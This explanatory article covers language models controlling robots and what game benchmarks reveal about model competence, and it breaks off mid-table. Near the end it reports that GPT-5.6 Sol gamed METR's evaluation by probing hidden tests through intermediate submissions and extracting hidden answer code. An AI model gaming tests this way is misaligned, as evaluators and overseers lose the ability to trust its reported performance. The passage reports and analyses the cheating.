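The lower layers use closed-loop control, which means they continually correct a movement using feedback on its effect. To hold the elbow at 90 degrees, the motor controller reads the joint's angle, compares it with the target, adjusts the current, and reads the angle again a thousandth of a second later. If the can is heavier than expected and the arm sags, the controller detects the change in the next readings and adds current.

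The agent loop also uses feedback, but it runs much more slowly. The models in Realtime-Bench took 2.9 to 11.1 seconds per action on average. A motor controller makes thousands of corrections in that time, and a robot that waited that long to correct its balance would fall.

Speed is the main reason to keep a language model in the upper layers. Another is that its training text contains plenty about where people keep lemonade but hardly anything about how much current a particular robot's elbow needs. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) describes a similar mismatch for models that control robots through code. Code consists of exact symbols, while a physical movement is continuous, partly random and dependent on the robot's shape, its calibration and what it touches.

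Some companies choose a small model for the planning layer, which reduces the delay. The robot maker Figure used one with 7 billion parameters, according to Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) in *Butter-Bench*. They write that this choice also suggests that demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher didn't yet need a more capable planner, because the movements were the harder part.

### Picking from a list of skills

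*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, one of the first designs to combine a large language model with a real robot. The robot had wheels, one arm and a library of short skills such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". The language model, Google's PaLM, only chose the next skill, and a network trained on robot data carried it out.

A language model on its own makes poor choices here because it doesn't know what the robot can do. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it might suggest a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one in the room. SayCan therefore multiplies two probabilities for every skill:

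score = P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the skill would succeed here and now)

PaLM provides the first number, from how probable it considers the skill's description as the next line of a plan. The second comes from a network that has learned, from the robot's camera images, how likely each skill is to succeed. With invented numbers, the first step after a spill might look like this:

| Skill | Useful | Would succeed | Score |
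|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

PaLM alone would try to pick up a sponge that isn't in view. When the harness uses both numbers, the robot looks for a sponge first. The harness adds "find a sponge" to the plan, scores every skill again, and keeps adding the highest-scoring skill until that skill is "done".

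Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, from single actions to requests with more than ten steps. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions, and the robot completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, these figures were 81% and 60%. When SayCan ignored the estimated probability that each skill would succeed, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%.

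The robot's movements were often less reliable than the system's plans. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for using a drawer, the system planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them. A better language model still helped. The same robot completed 74% of the 101 instructions with the better model and 61% with FLAN, an older and smaller Google model.

SayCan also gave PaLM no direct feedback on whether a skill had worked. Once the robot attempted a skill, the harness added it to the plan either way. If the sponge slipped out of the gripper, PaLM's prompt still listed "pick up the sponge" as a completed step. The success estimates could sometimes reveal the problem.

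### Writing the control code

With a fixed list of skills, a robot can't follow an instruction such as "move right until you see the apple" unless somebody has trained that skill. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had the language model write a short program instead. For the apple, it might be:

```
while not camera.sees("apple"):
    robot.move(right=0.1)      # metres per second
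robot.stop()
```

The model writes the program once, before the robot moves. The program then checks the camera as often as the object detector allows, without calling the model again. This lets a slow model create a fast closed loop. Voyager similarly used programs as actions in Minecraft.

A model can also turn vague words into numbers when it writes code. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the same movement "but faster" and to the left, and the model reverses the direction and doubles the speed, though nobody had told it how much faster to go.

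Liang and colleagues measured success in a simulation with an arm, ten coloured blocks and ten bowls, using 50 trials per task. They compared their method with a language model that planned in ordinary sentences and with CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations. Some of the tasks had many steps, while others required precise positions, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. These are the success rates:

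| Tasks | CLIPort | Plans in sentences | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, many steps | 78.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| Familiar, precise positions | 97.3% | Not applicable | 89.3% |
| New, many steps | 0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| New, precise positions | About 0% | Not applicable | 62.0% |

CLIPort placed blocks more precisely than the language model in tasks it had been trained on, but it failed at new ones. The language model needed only one worked example for each familiar task and could recombine what it had learned.

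The model relied on functions supplied by the harness. Some located objects, and another picked up an object and put it down somewhere else. The model could only write programs about objects these functions could detect and actions they could perform. Liang and colleagues also demonstrated the method on real robots, which drew shapes, moved toys and worked in a kitchen, but they reported no success rates for these demonstrations.

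Before running a program, Liang and colleagues' harness checked it for a few commands that could be dangerous to the computer. It didn't check whether the arm would hit anything, and they acknowledge that they couldn't tell in advance whether a program was correct. Some later systems keep the model involved after the program starts. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes designs that write code, run it, monitor the result and revise the code in a loop.

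### Directing a network trained on robot data

Some movements are very hard to program by hand. Tying a bow, for example, requires constant small adjustments because the ribbon lies differently each time. A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns such movements from recordings of robots. It takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs a movement, such as a new set of joint angles.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind combines a language model with a VLA. The language model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks with people, observes the room, splits the task into steps and tracks which are complete. The VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, turns each step into movement. If a step fails, ER 2 can detect the failure and have the VLA try again, which SayCan couldn't reliably do.

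ER 2 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast general model, and outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). It is therefore similar to a language model playing a game through tool calls, with the VLA in place of the controller and the player's hands. Together, the two models can handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. These tasks are long for a robot but short compared with a Pokémon run, which lasts for weeks.

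A smaller version of the VLA runs on the robot, so it works without a network connection. Google DeepMind can adapt it to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of work and usually fewer than 200 examples, whereas a language model can start playing a new game with no examples.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a new VLA, after testing it on more than 200 tasks. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to an earlier model, depending on the type of task, and the robot worked 20% to 30% faster. Single tasks varied more than that. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives three:

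| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

This is fast progress, but Google DeepMind's claim of "human-level dexterity" on the *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page is hard to reconcile with a robot that fails almost half the time with a dustpan.

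Google DeepMind also tried the system with Mercedes-Benz on working car production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in a container in the order the line would need them. ER tracked the overall job while the VLA moved the arms and hands. The system succeeded 96% of the time, but Google disclosed neither the number of trials nor how long the task took, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report.

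It is also unclear whether the 96% success rate refers to single brackets or whole containers. If it refers to brackets and a container holds 20, the robot would fill a container without a mistake only about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). If it refers to containers, the robot is far more reliable.

### Project Fetch

A language model can also help people who have never programmed a robot. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet.

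The teams first steered the robodog with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect a laptop to its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), write their own program to steer it, track its position, and detect the ball. Finally, the robodog had to find the ball and bring it back without a person steering it.

According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without it completed six. Claude helped most with connecting to the hardware. There are several ways to connect to the robot, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method too early and still had no connection by lunch, so the organisers gave it a hint.

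The team without Claude was faster at two of the tasks, writing a steering program and tracking the robodog's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) repeated the experiment with Opus 4.7 in three trials. A researcher plugged the laptop into the robodog, entered the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to go on to the next task. Opus 4.7 did the rest in Claude Code.

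| | Four tasks that both teams completed | Five tasks, including one that only the Claude team completed | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not completed | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 38 times as fast as the team without Claude and 19 times as fast as the team with it. The comparison overstates the model's advantage a little, because the people were beginners who had to agree on what to do, and an experienced roboticist would have been faster than either team. But this can't explain most of the gap. In less than a year, Claude went from being unable to connect to an unfamiliar robot to doing it in minutes. Ilie and colleagues add that Anthropic had made no particular effort to improve Claude's robotics skills.

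These tasks mainly involved programming. The manufacturer's software already controlled the robodog's legs and balance, so Claude could just send it a direction and a speed. Ilie and colleagues stress that the experiment did not require Claude to work on that low-level control.

### Why the ball didn't come back

Opus 4.7 got the robodog behind the ball and in position to knock it towards the starting point, but failed to bring the ball back. People had done this with the handheld controller after some practice, by nudging the ball gently, watching where it went and adjusting the next nudge.

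A simple calculation shows why Claude can't do the same by choosing each movement itself. Between two decisions, the ball travels

distance = speed × time between decisions

Ilie and colleagues give no speed for the ball, so assume half a metre per second and ignore the fact that it slows down. The last three rows use average times between actions from Realtime-Bench:

| Who decides | Time between decisions | The ball rolls |
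|---|---|---|
| A program that checks 20 times per second | 0.05 seconds | 2.5 cm |
| A person | 0.87 seconds | 44 cm |
| The fastest model | 2.9 seconds | 1.45 m |
| The slowest model | 11.1 seconds | 5.55 m |

A moving beach ball will have changed position by the time the model has analysed the camera image, because the harness cannot pause the physical world as it can pause a game emulator.

Claude therefore had to write a program to do the steering, as the people did for the last task. This removes most of the delay, but the program also has to make corrections of the right size. Say the ball is off course by a distance *e*, and each nudge moves it back by *k* × *e*. The remaining error is

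new error = (1 − *k*) × *e*

If *k* = 0.5, an error of 40 cm shrinks to 20, then 10, then 5. If *k* = 2.5, the same error becomes 60 cm on the other side, then 90 cm on the first side, then 135 cm on the other, and the ball zigzags away. The right value depends on the ball's weight, the floor's friction and how the robot's legs hit the ball. Whoever writes the program has to find it by nudging the ball and watching, and a beach ball rolls differently each time.

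Ilie and colleagues say only that Claude's attempts were poorly controlled, so we can't tell whether the cause was overcorrection, delay or something else. The robot was capable of the task, because a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that made it fetch the ball. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely do the same with more time and a better harness.

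The first experiment also showed what happens without feedback. The team with Claude told its robodog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot kept walking towards the people there until an organiser grabbed it and switched it off. A closed-loop command would have used the lidar to check the distance as the robot walked and stopped it in time.

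### Passing the butter

In October 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in practical jobs, published a test of the planning layer alone. Sharrock and colleagues chose a small wheeled robot with a camera, lidar and a tray, which is simple enough to need no VLA. The language model controlled it through a ReAct-style loop, with tools to drive a given distance, turn, take photos, show a map, go to a point on the map, return to the charger and exchange messages with people. Ordinary software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance.

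The overall job was to deliver butter in an office. Five tasks tested parts of it, and a sixth combined them:

- **Search:** drive to the exit and find some packages.
- **Infer:** work out which package contains butter, from a label about keeping the contents cold.
- **Absence:** notice that the person who ordered the butter isn't at their desk, and ask where they are or keep looking.
- **Wait:** stay until the person confirms that they have taken the butter.
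- **Plan:** reach the kitchen in moves of at most four metres each.
- **Whole job:** collect the butter, deliver it and return to the charger within 15 minutes.

Each model had five attempts per task. Three people also did the tasks remotely with the same tools, without knowing the building or the tasks beforehand.

| | Search | Infer | Absence | Wait | Plan | Whole job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
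| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Fine motor skills can't explain this gap, since the people used the same slow, simple controls. Many of the failures involved interactions with people. In one run, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and left for the charger six seconds later.

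The planning scores probably overstate the models' ability. The models tended to choose points on a straight line to the kitchen, even through walls. After repeated failures, the robot sometimes drifted around the corner by accident and ended up close enough to finish. Sharrock and colleagues explain Opus 4.1's 60% this way.

The Infer scores may understate Opus 4.1's ability. In one attempt, the model tentatively identified the right bag and turned the robot for a better look. It turned too far, overcorrected, lost sight of the packages and gave up. The attempt counted as a failure, although checking before answering is usually sensible.

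Sharrock and colleagues also conclude that extra training for robotics doesn't help with this kind of work, because Gemini ER 1.5 did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence for this is weak. ER 1.5 succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 30, a difference that could easily be chance. Google also hadn't disclosed which version of Gemini 2.5 it built ER 1.5 from. ER 1.5's speed was closer to that of the smaller Flash model, so the training may have helped a weaker model perform nearly as well as Pro.

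All of these models are from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher, at least on Search and Plan.

### A drive on Mars

A slow model is much less of a problem if the robot can't receive quick instructions anyway. A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so nobody can steer a rover live. On December 10, 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. At that speed, it covers about 65 metres in the forty minutes it takes to send a picture to Earth and receive a reply.

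Drivers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore plan each route in advance as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Claude planned the waypoints for that drive and for a 210-metre drive two days earlier. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), these were the first AI-planned drives on another world.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains how the engineers and Claude worked:

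1. The engineers gave Claude Code data and lessons from their years of driving the rover.
2. Claude studied images taken from orbit and built a path out of ten-metre segments.
3. It criticised its own route and revised the waypoints.
4. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that JPL had developed for its rovers.
5. The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that checks more than 500,000 variables.
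6. They reviewed the route, changed it slightly and sent it to Mars.

In one change, the drivers divided the route more finely through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. They had pictures from the ground that Claude hadn't seen. Claude's plan was open-loop, but the rover followed it with closed-loop control, using its own navigation system to steer around obstacles between waypoints.

The drivers supplied their experience beforehand and corrected the result, so NASA JPL goes a little too far in describing the route as the work of AI "without the input of human route planners". The engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time they spend on planning. Two successful drives are evidence that it can produce a good draft, but not of how often a route would fail if nobody reviewed it.

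### What games hide

A harness that reads a game's memory gets exact information, such as a Pokémon character's position at (5, 8). A robot has to estimate its position from sensors, and the estimate is less reliable because wheels slip, lidar readings vary and shadows look like objects. Small errors also grow with distance. If a rover's estimate of its direction is off by one degree and isn't corrected, the rover ends a 246-metre drive more than four metres to one side. Object detection can also fail when the image is clear. In the first Project Fetch, the team with Claude trained its detector to find a green ball, and it worked until somebody put the ball on green artificial grass.

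A robot also changes with use. Its joints loosen, its camera shifts in its mount and its battery runs down, whereas an emulator handles every button press the same way. So a program with the right value of *k* on Monday may overcorrect on Friday. A robot also can't spend weeks trying one idea after another, as Claude did in Victory Road, because it has to return to its charger.

During the development of Butter-Bench, the charger malfunctioned while the battery was at 19%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 repeatedly tried to dock, and its output turned into pages of jokes, including a musical about docking. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with newer models, though Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

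An emulator can save the whole state of a game and return to it later, so researchers can test a model a thousand times from the same moment or run a hundred copies at once. With a robot, somebody has to put the objects back in place after each attempt. Ten thousand five-minute attempts with one robot would take 35 days without a break. This is why Butter-Bench has only five attempts per task and Project Fetch only three trials, which makes their percentages very uncertain.

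Simulations restore some of what is lost when a model moves from a game to a physical device, and JPL uses one every day. But no simulation reproduces every grain of sand, whereas a program can imitate a puzzle game exactly. Sharrock and colleagues used a real robot partly because simulations don't reliably predict how messy the real world is.

The biggest difference is that some mistakes are permanent, while losing a battle in Pokémon does little harm. In 2009, NASA's Spirit rover drove into soft sand and never got out. Early in the Butter-Bench tests, a model drove its robot towards stairs because its instructions didn't say that the robot had wheels. After Sharrock and colleagues added this, models tried to avoid stairs but often failed to recognise them. Once, a model drove over the edge while moving closer to take a warning photo.

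A robot can't recover from such mistakes, so the system has to prevent them. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can stop the robot when a person comes too close. The model also has to refuse dangerous requests, and Google DeepMind tests this with several hundred harmful instructions disguised as ordinary ones. ER 2 resisted 82% of them, according to 凤凰网, and Gemini 4 Argon, a newer general model, resisted 99.5%. In both Claude projects, people made the final check. JPL's drivers reviewed the route before sending it, and a researcher approved Opus 4.7's commands to the robodog.

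## What does success at a game say about competence at other work?

David Hershey, who built Claude Plays Pokémon and helps Anthropic's customers develop agents, told Engadget that he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasted hours on wrong guesses before dropping them, but earlier models would have held on to them indefinitely. On its third run, Claude deliberately let its whole team faint to get out of the Mt. Moon cave, since the game then returns the player to a Pokémon Center. Afterward it deleted its notes on the cave because it wrongly believed it had got through. An agent on a long software project might likewise find an unusual way out of a dead end, or delete notes it still needs.

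This is a reason to watch how a model behaves over a long run rather than treat the final result as a measurement. Hershey doubted that Pokémon would stay useful as a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), because a model might finish it after improving slightly at a few skills. According to Tom's Hardware, CozyBlaze also warned against treating the Portal run as a benchmark and said that many problems remained.

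Anyone who infers from a finished game that a model can do other long tasks relies on three premises:

1. Finishing the game requires a certain ability, such as planning over thousands of steps.
2. The model finished the game by using that ability.
3. The ability also works outside the game.

### How much planning does Pokémon need?

A game can take weeks without requiring anyone to plan weeks ahead. Most of Pokémon consists of errands that take minutes, and the player can recover from almost any mistake. Slides about *LMGAME-BENCH* argue that Pokémon Red is a poor test for a different reason, which is that its battles are too easy and navigating from raw images is too hard. If so, a model's progress depends mainly on how well it interprets images.

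The failures of early 2025 models at Pokémon Red seem to be weak evidence about their planning, because a model that can't tell a wall from a path will fail however well it plans. *Research Notes*, an account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 playing the game, describes their vision as "Bad. Really Bad." It also mentions the idea of adding a second copy of Claude just to give directions, partly to avoid paying about $1,500 for the 50,000 steps it might take to get through Mt. Moon.

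Claude Fable 5 has finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots, so navigation is no longer too hard. This is good evidence that its vision has improved, but the game's battles are as easy as before.

### What did the model use to win?

A model may finish a game by remembering the answers, even if the game is supposed to require reasoning. *LMGAME-BENCH* tested this with Ace Attorney, a courtroom game in which the player looks for contradictions in witnesses' testimony. Models whose output was more similar to transcripts that fans had published also got further in the game. The researchers then changed the names, rephrased the text and required the models to reason before answering. After that, similarity to the transcripts no longer correlated with success, and the models' ranking matched ratings of their reasoning.

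Recall mattered less in Super Mario Bros. The researchers shuffled pictures from the first level and asked models to put them in order. A few models could partly do this, but they didn't consistently play better.

A rough calculation shows how much the alternative explanations matter. Suppose that half of all models are good planners, and that we learn only that a certain model finished a game. With these invented chances of finishing, we get:

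| | Famous game, helpful harness | New game, plain harness |
|---|---|---|
| A good planner finishes | 90% | 60% |
| A poor planner finishes | 60% | 5% |
| Chance that a model which finished is a good planner | 60% | 92% |

Finishing the famous game raises the chance that a model is a good planner only from 50% to 60%, because poor planners often finish it too. Finishing the new game is much stronger evidence of good planning, although good planners finish it less often than the famous one. Failure is more informative in the famous game, where it lowers the chance to 20%, compared with 30% in the new game.

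### Can an agent finish a task without understanding its surroundings?

Even a model that gets no help from memory may finish a task knowing little about the place it was in. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* with a method called Task2Quiz. They generated 30 text worlds of 3 to 20 rooms each and added locked doors and useless keys. The agent first carried out errands designed to take it past as many rooms and objects as possible. It then answered questions about where things were, how the rooms connected, which key fitted which lock, and whether a door or box was locked.

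A program worked out the correct answers from the world's data and the agent's own record. If the agent had never been in the kitchen, for example, the correct answer to a question about an apple there was that it couldn't know. The results covered 224 tasks and 1,967 questions:

| Model | Tasks completed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
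| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

GPT-5.1 completed twice as many tasks as Qwen3-32B but answered fewer questions correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor proxy for understanding.

The scoring may exaggerate this reversal. A model that completes few tasks probably sees less of the world, so "I can't know" is the correct answer to more of its quiz questions. A cautious model could then score well because it had completed few tasks.

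The differences between types of question are more convincing. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 62.5% of questions about where things were, but only 35.9% of those about hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked. An agent has to try opening the box to find that out, and Liu and colleagues think agents rarely do so because their training rewards finishing tasks in few steps. Skipping this check is sensible if the agent only has to fetch an apple from the table, but it becomes a problem if the next task involves the box.

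Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these worlds are much simpler than a commercial game, and the average task needs only four to six actions. The results show that a model can complete short tasks without understanding the world it acts in. In a long game, later tasks often depend on what the player learned in earlier ones, so a lack of understanding should hurt performance more.

### Are good players also good at other tests?

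*LMGAME-BENCH* compared eight models' rankings in five games with their rankings on 20 other tests. The Sokoban ranking resembled those on maths and coding tests, and the Ace Attorney ranking resembled the one on a language test. The rankings in Tetris and 2048 resembled those on pattern-recognition puzzles.

These links are plausible, but eight models are too few to establish them. Five games and 20 tests make 100 pairs, so we should expect about five pairs to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance even if no game was related to any test.

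The researchers also tried to predict each game's ranking with a formula based on the models' results in language, physics, vision, maths and coding. The predictions scored 0.93 for Sokoban, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.30 for Super Mario Bros. and 0.25 for 2048. The formula has six adjustable numbers (a weight for each subject and a constant) and was fitted to only eight models, so the close match for Sokoban isn't surprising. The researchers still attribute the 2048 ranking mainly to maths and coding, although the formula predicted it poorly. Most models scored only slightly above random play in 2048, so chance probably had a large effect on their order.

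The main difficulty is that stronger models tend to be better at everything, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. Among children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, a newer model may beat an older one at both Sokoban and maths without either skill depending on the other. Sokoban scores can still help someone guess which of two models is better at maths, but they would stop being a reliable guide if a company trained its model on Sokoban.

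### What does a model learn from Sokoban?

The same researchers did train a model on Sokoban, and separately on Tetris. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and simplified versions of the games. Reinforcement learning rewarded progress and charged a small penalty for each action. These are some of the scores before and after:

| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
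| Sokoban, 6-by-6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Blocksworld, ordinary sentences | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban almost doubled the Tetris score, tripled the score on two-dimensional Blocksworld (a puzzle about stacking blocks), and helped with shopping on a simulated website. It made no real difference to maths, and the score for database queries fell by 7.5 points.

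In the two Blocksworld rows, the model improved a lot when the blocks appeared as a layout of symbols, as in the games, but not when sentences described them. If it had learned to plan in general, both scores should have gone up, so it seems to have learned something narrower, such as how to plan on a grid.

Telling the untrained model to write out its thoughts between special markers changed its scores. But according to the *LMGAME-BENCH* slides, the trained models beat it on two-dimensional Blocksworld with or without those markers, so learning the answer format doesn't fully explain the improvement. Training on maths problems improved performance at Tetris, but training on Tetris had no effect on maths. Training on a mixture of Sokoban and maths improved both, but less than training on each separately.

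Other groups have reported that practice at games improves maths. The slides question one of these results, from a project called SPIRAL, because its baseline scores for a comparison model were far below those the model's developer had published. A baseline that is too low makes any improvement look larger.

These experiments show that training a model on one game can make it much better at that game and worse at something useful. They don't settle whether a model that already plays well is also good at office work, because a model that finishes Pokémon in a harness does so without any change to its weights.

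### Strong programmers that played badly, and the reverse

Poor performance at a game can be a very misleading guide to a model's usefulness at other work. Before its game training, the small Qwen model solved 89.5% of the maths word problems but only 11.3% of the easy Sokoban levels. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the best programming models of late 2025, yet it needed 112,000 steps to find a key in Pokémon's Cinnabar mansion.

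The reason is probably that programming and Pokémon have different bottlenecks. A programmer works with text, error messages often identify what went wrong, and the files can be reread. In Pokémon, Claude had to interpret small pictures, and it got no explanation when a move failed. Weakness at a game is therefore poor evidence about a model's competence at work that doesn't involve the same difficulties.

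Some models did well at games but poorly in other settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue twice in 2025, using a harness built for the game, but it did far worse than people at delivering butter in an office. OpenAI's o3 had the best results on most of the games in *LMGAME-BENCH*, but in AI Village it spent almost a week on spreadsheets when its goal was to play games.

Descriptions of language models as good at coding and bad at games are now mostly out of date. In ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than people did. The earlier gap between coding and game-playing is still a useful warning that a model can be much better at one task than at another.

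### When every model finishes

A test can rank models only if they get different scores. Pokémon separated models well in 2025, when some got stuck for months and others finished, but it can't do so once every leading model finishes. ARC-AGI-3 is already close to this point.

Speed distinguishes between models for longer, because a record can keep falling and, for a complex game, it is rarely possible to prove that nobody could do better. *SpeedrunBench*, from October 2026, is based on speedrunning, in which players compete to finish games as fast as possible. It covers nine games, including Pokémon, Super Mario Bros. and Civilization.

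Of the three models that won the first badge in Pokémon, the fastest took four times as long as the human record and the slowest took almost twelve times as long. But the record belongs to a specialist who has practised the route, so the fastest model may still be quicker than most people.

The benchmark also tests whether agents can improve a route. In this part they don't play live. The agent writes out every button press for the whole level, frame by frame, and a program replays it and reports whether it reached the goal and how long it took. The agent then has another try, for 200 rounds. Some agents started with nothing, and others received a working but slow route of 9,498 frames. These are the results, in frames, for one level of SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario Bros.:

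| Model | Started with nothing | Started with the slow route | Slow route, plus up to 200 trial replays per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | Never finished | 8,887 | 2,228 |

Starting with a slow but working route helped GLM 5.2, which couldn't find one by itself, but held the other agents back. They made only small improvements to that route, though they could find routes about four or five times as fast when they started with nothing. In Pokémon, no agent improved its starting route by more than 1%.

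A likely explanation is that a change early in the route shifts everything after it, so a large edit usually breaks the run, and small edits are safer when agents get only one test per round. When agents could test up to 200 versions before submitting one, they abandoned the slow route, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7% of the human record.

If this carries over to other work, an agent given a slow but working program may make small improvements when it should rewrite the program, unless it can test its ideas with little effort. This is worth testing on real programs.

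*SpeedrunBench* also compared ten models on Pokémon and on Tuxemon, a similar but much less famous game. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.18, where 0 means no relationship. *SpeedrunBench* concludes that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one. The evidence is weak, because the models' improvements in Pokémon were all within 1%, and a ranking based on such small differences may be mostly due to chance.

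### A hundred games instead of one

A single game can't show whether a model is good at games in general. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose to measure general intelligence by sampling from all the games that people could invent and enjoy. They argue that people design games as small versions of real activities, so the full range of games should exercise nearly every human skill.

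As a start, Ying and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write simplified versions of popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. People then played these and described what needed fixing, which took about half an hour per game. The team produced 100 games this way and keeps 90 private. New games can replace old ones as models improve or learn the existing set.

In one study, 106 people each played ten games for two minutes per game. Seven models played for the same amount of game time, but the game paused every second while the model chose its next actions. With the median person's score set to 100, the best model scored 8.5.

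The score of 8.5 depends a good deal on the method of averaging. Ying and colleagues used the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, and they raised any score below 1 to 1. Suppose a model gets a score of 1 on 35 games and a score of 30 on the other 65, which is roughly the pattern they found. Its ordinary average is about 20, but its geometric mean is about 9. The geometric mean is a good choice because it stops a few huge scores from hiding many failures. But a geometric mean of 8.5 doesn't mean that the model typically scored 8.5% as much as a person.

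Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, since the models did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules. These models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now old, and current models would probably do much better, since ARC-AGI-3 scores rose during 2026.

Sampling many games strengthens the inference, because a model that does well on a random sample will probably do well on other games from the same source. But the source here is casual games that a person can learn in two minutes. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to add longer games with richer stories. Even a perfect sample of games would leave out work that nobody would do for fun, such as reconciling accounts, and much of what companies want from agents is work of that kind.

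### Games and METR's hours of software work

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures performance on tasks closer to paid work. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and a larger share of shorter ones.

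The time a person needs to finish a game isn't directly comparable to a model's time horizon, which summarises success rates over many tasks. GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal in 108 hours, about three times as long as a human player needs, so Crystal is roughly a 36-hour task for a person. METR's standard method gives GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, a time horizon of only 11.3 hours. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 was better at long tasks, because it finished only one game. Crystal also lets players recover from mistakes, marks progress with badges and has walkthroughs on the internet. In a 36-hour software project, an error in the third hour may go unnoticed and ruin the result.

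A time horizon has its own problems, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct harness. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with such runs:

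| Runs in which the model cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
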